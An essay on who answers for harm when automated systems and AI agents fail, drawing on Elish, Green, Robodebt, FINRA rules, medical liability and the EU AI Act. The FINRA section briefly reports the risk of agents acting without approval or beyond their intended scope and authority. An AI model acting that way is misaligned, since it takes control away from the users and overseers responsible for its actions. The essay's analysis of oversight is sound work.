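An organisation that accepts the risk of a failure also has to settle who will answer to the people it hurts. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an outcome, bear its consequences and put it right. It requires four things:

- someone who must explain what happened
- someone who had the power to prevent it
- someone who pays for the damage
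- a way for the injured person to contest the outcome, in front of somebody who can change it

In a small general practice working on paper, one doctor could cover nearly all of this. She had read the hospital's letter and could refuse to sign, her insurer would pay, and the patient knew to go to her.

Suppose the practice then buys AI agents, and one drops a sentence from a letter. Perhaps only the vendor's engineers can find out why. The manager who chose the settings could have prevented the error, but the claim is against the pharmacist whose name is on the approval, and the patient has an app with no telephone number. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. In the PocketOS deletion, the founder, the maker of the coding tool, the model's developer and the hosting company each controlled part of what went wrong.

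The split also makes another accident more likely, because the vendor has less reason to change its software when only the pharmacist is liable for an error, and the pharmacist can't change it.

### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but in this case blaming the operator protects the system.

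One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". But a pipe had been clogging for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

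Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the public story left out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

She works from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her article can't show how often this happens. It didn't happen after a technician's mistake at Knight Capital. The SEC took action against the firm, because the SEC's market access rule put the duty on the firm.

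When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because they could interrupt the agent at any point (quoted in Passi and Singh). But a user who doesn't know what the agent has done can't tell when to interrupt it, and after an accident people can still ask why she didn't.

### Rules that require a human

Many governments have responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt.

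Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court worried that the scores might be wrong or biased, so it required a written warning and relied on judges' discretion. Green replies that judges often use that discretion to override such scores in harsher and racially biased ways. He thinks the court had little evidence that a judge's oversight would make the program trustworthy.

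The second harm is the one Elish describes. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it. The chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green doesn't excuse the investigation, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because the chief chose to use the system and the vendors chose to sell it.

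Green would let an agency use a system only after justifying it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then getting public approval. This puts the burden on people who can still reject the whole project. But it is slow, and it depends on the agency writing an honest justification.

Most of Green's evidence comes from people using risk scores and predictions. A judge has nothing to check a risk score against when making the decision, whereas someone approving a prescription can open the hospital's letter. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors. The evidence therefore supports saying that people can't reliably oversee these tools, but not that they can't oversee them at all.

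### What a signature is good for

The obvious answer is a named person, because someone who will suffer for a mistake has a reason to look for it. If nobody's name is on the decision, probably nobody reads it. Castro (2026), a physician and consultant, takes this view of medicine in *AI in clinical documentation*. He wants no AI recommendation to carry authority until a person has documented that they reviewed it, though he concedes that clicking "sign" isn't the same as being the author.

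The reply is right about the incentive, but the incentive depends on what the signatory can see. Roughly:

value of a check to the signatory = chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × cost to her of missing it

Suppose 2% of proposed dose changes are wrong, and missing one costs the pharmacist the equivalent of £10,000. If she can open the hospital's letter and would find 80% of the errors, each check is worth £160 to her, so she will make time for it. If her screen shows only the agent's note and she would find only 1% of them, a check is worth £2. Doubling the penalty raises that to just £4, so it is much better to show her the letter.

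A stronger version of the reply is that a pharmacist who knows she will be liable can refuse to approve anything until the practice shows her the letters, so having to sign gives her bargaining power. That works if she can refuse without losing her job. It works better for someone senior, such as a chief executive, who can delay a release or hire more reviewers. A pharmacist with a queue of approvals usually can't do either. This is a good reason for the US rule that a broker's chief executive must certify the firm's trading controls.

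### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated programme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, had no signatory. It began with pilots in 2015. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces long extracts from the report's overview.

The Department of Human Services had for years compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. The department would claim a debt only after that, if at all.

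Robodebt removed the officer's check. Software found the mismatch, and the department told the person to explain it online. If she didn't, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as her actual earnings.

In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, with no earnings. The rules let her earn A$150 a fortnight, then cut her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the whole year, and the software spreads this over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$175 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$2,275 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to about A$2,500. She owes nothing, because the law based benefits on what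 people actually earned in each fortnight.

A compliance officer would probably have found this out with one telephone call. Now the woman had to prove it herself, for work done up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and it sent many letters to old addresses. If people didn't reply, the software averaged the annual figure. It often did the same when they did reply, because people who confirmed that the figure was correct weren't warned how the software would use it.

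From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The department could have predicted this, because only about 40% of people had made contact in the pilots. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people.

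Elish's crumple zone is normally an employee. Robodebt had taken the employee out, so the nearest human was the person who received the letter.

### Who answered for Robodebt

Nobody could explain a debt to the person who supposedly owed it, because the notices gave no reasons. The power to prevent the scheme lay with ministers and senior officials. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation.

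The omission of averaging from a Cabinet paper is a problem for Green's remedy as well as for the government. The remedy would have required officials to describe averaging in a public written justification, and the commission thought that changing the law to permit averaging would certainly have met opposition. But officials might have left averaging out of that justification too.

Some people who contested their debts won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down income averaging in many cases while the scheme continued. Each ruling corrected only one person's debt, and the software kept making the same mistake for everyone else, including people who never appealed. The national ombudsman also investigated, but the Department of Social Services at first withheld the earlier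 warning and gave the ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging.

The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the royal commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By then, SBS reports, the scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. The commission advised against a special compensation scheme because it thought one would be too complex, and preferred raising welfare payments for everyone. In 2025 the government nevertheless agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, funded by taxpayers, including some of the people the scheme had wrongly pursued.

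The commissioner named some individuals in a sealed chapter. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the bodies due to receive parts of it, including the federal police and the anti-corruption commission. The public service regulator later found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, for example by failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice. Many failed projects have lesser consequences for individuals, but these findings came years after the harm. The commission also wanted the law to state clearly that the regulator can investigate former heads of agencies.

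The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Report of the Royal Commission* promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services". A human there helps if she has the file, the power to demand pay records, and the authority to drop the case, as the old compliance officers did. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* concludes that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm.

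### Finance: the firm answers

US brokers can't pass responsibility to a machine or a supplier. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reminds firms in its 2026 *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (published in 2025) that its rules apply whatever technology they use. Under Rule 3110, a firm must have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" for its business. It must still supervise any work it outsources.

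The 2026 edition has a new section on AI agents, which lists several risks. An agent may act without a person's approval or go beyond the scope and authority the user meant to give it. Its many steps may also make an outcome hard to trace or explain, which complicates an audit. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to put a person in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.

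These are suggestions, and the document states that it creates no new requirements. A firm could ignore them all and break no rule unless its supervision proved inadequate. Firms can therefore choose controls that suit them, but they may learn what "reasonably designed" requires for an agent only when FINRA brings a case. Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, reports in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that FINRA's members are starting to explore agents that execute trades, as well as agents that look for fraud or market manipulation. Ruppert adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge that human employees have, and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision is designed for.

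### Medicine: the clinician who signs

Much of the responsibility for AI-drafted records falls on the clinician. In Castro's account, the model produces the reasoning, the vendor disclaims responsibility for it, the health system installs the tool, and a doctor reviews the text and signs. He thinks the courts haven't fully settled who is liable, and expects them to do so only after a patient is harmed. His article is one doctor's opinion, but the gap he describes is real.

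A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and that this caused the injury. A hospital may be liable for its employee's negligence, and sometimes for its own failings. These rules developed around professionals who made their own decisions, and they fit less well when the mistake that caused the injury was in a summary that any competent colleague would also have believed.

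### The EU: provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for "high-risk" systems between the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

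None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 EU lawmakers moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 partly addresses Green's objection, since it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. But Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority and support is more promising, because a regulator can check whether a reviewer had the time and power to stop something.

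The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Robodebt might still have fallen outside the Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as dividing a year's income by 26. An organisation shouldn't decide how much accountability a process needs by asking whether the software counts as AI.

### One wrong dose under three designs

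The invented patient's dose doubled because a vendor's letter agent left out a condition the hospital had set, and the pharmacist who approved the change saw only the agent's note. In this example, she then fainted, broke a hip and needed £20,000 of care. The table applies the logic of each design to her case, although no rule for brokers covers a general practice.

| Design | Who answers first | Evidence that would decide it | How the patient could still lose |
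|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | The practice, as the firm | Its written procedures, its tests of the new agent version, and its reasons for showing only the note | The practice shows that its supervision was reasonable |
| Medicine | The pharmacist who approved | What her screen showed, how long she had, and whether a competent colleague would have opened the letter | A competent colleague would have approved it too |
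| EU AI Act | The vendor for the design, the practice for the use | The vendor's instructions, the logs, and the pharmacist's training and authority | Each blames the other, or the logs have gone |

The medical design does worst here. If the pharmacist should have opened the letter, she takes the blame for a screen that other people designed. If nobody would have opened it, she wasn't negligent, and the patient has to bring a new claim against somebody else.

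Under the EU design, the vendor might say that its instructions required the practice to display the letter, and the practice might say that the vendor's default hid it. A good audit trail would settle that. But the AI Act mainly lets authorities investigate and fine companies, and a fine wouldn't compensate the patient for her hip. For that she would look to other law, such as the EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product. Countries must apply these rules to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The AI Act's right to an explanation wouldn't help her either, because it doesn't cover AI in medical devices, and the law would probably class a prescribing agent as a medical device.

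The finance design suits her best because she knows whom to approach, and because the practice chose the agents, decided what the pharmacist would see, and can change both. It would be better still for her if the practice had to pay first, even if its supervision was reasonable, and argue with the vendor afterwards. But a small practice could then face a bill for a fault it had no way to find. Insurance can cover the bill, but the practice needs evidence to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor may be the only one that has it.

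### Arranging it before anyone gets hurt

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to that evidence before adopting an agent. A deployer should require access to the logs of any incident, the right to an independent assessment, and clear rules on how long the vendor keeps data and when it must disclose that data. The deployer should also define what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh's definition includes a right answer from an unsound method, such as the fruit-fly result that passed by luck.

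They also want each organisation to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest an output before anyone relies on it, and to give those people paid time for the work. Teams would have their own review practices and ways to escalate problems, and the organisation would have audits. The advice is sensible, but it comes from fieldwork in science and nobody has tested it. A large hospital can probably get audit rights from a vendor, but a general practice with four doctors may have to join with others to get them, or buy a different product.

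Research offers little help with the choice. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports published up to September 2026. Thirteen described systems that met all the review's criteria for agentic behaviour, and only two of those evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. None of the 28 studied accountability or redress after an AI error. The review covered only nursing and journal articles in English, so such a study may exist elsewhere. But one would expect to find it in nursing, which has licences, regulators and complaint procedures.

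A hospital group could run a first study with records it already has. It could take 50 known AI errors and find out how many of the patients learned of the error, how long each waited for an explanation, whether anyone with the power to change the process heard about it, and who paid. It could then compare these with 50 errors that did not involve AI.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) gives the most concrete advice on letting people contest a decision. It says a government that automates decisions should give people a clear path to a review, explain the process in plain language, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The government should also consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. The commission also recommended that the benefits agency stop pursuing a debt while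 the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. That last measure would have changed the most for people pursued under Robodebt, because the agency would have borne the consequences of a slow review.

Publishing rules is less useful for an AI agent, because nobody can tell from a model's code why it dropped a sentence. The practice would do better to give the patient the note, the original letter and the name of someone who can reverse the decision.

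The commission also wanted the agency to identify tribunal cases that raise wider issues and send them to senior officials. This addresses the weakness that let Robodebt continue, and it matters at least as much with agents. When the patient with the broken hip complains, the practice should correct her dose and then look for other patients harmed by the same error.

An organisation can test all this with an invented complaint. A staff member poses as a patient who was given the wrong tablets, using only the contact details that real patients have. A manager records how long it takes to reach a person who can open the original letter, whether that person can stop the next prescription, and whether anyone looks for other affected patients.
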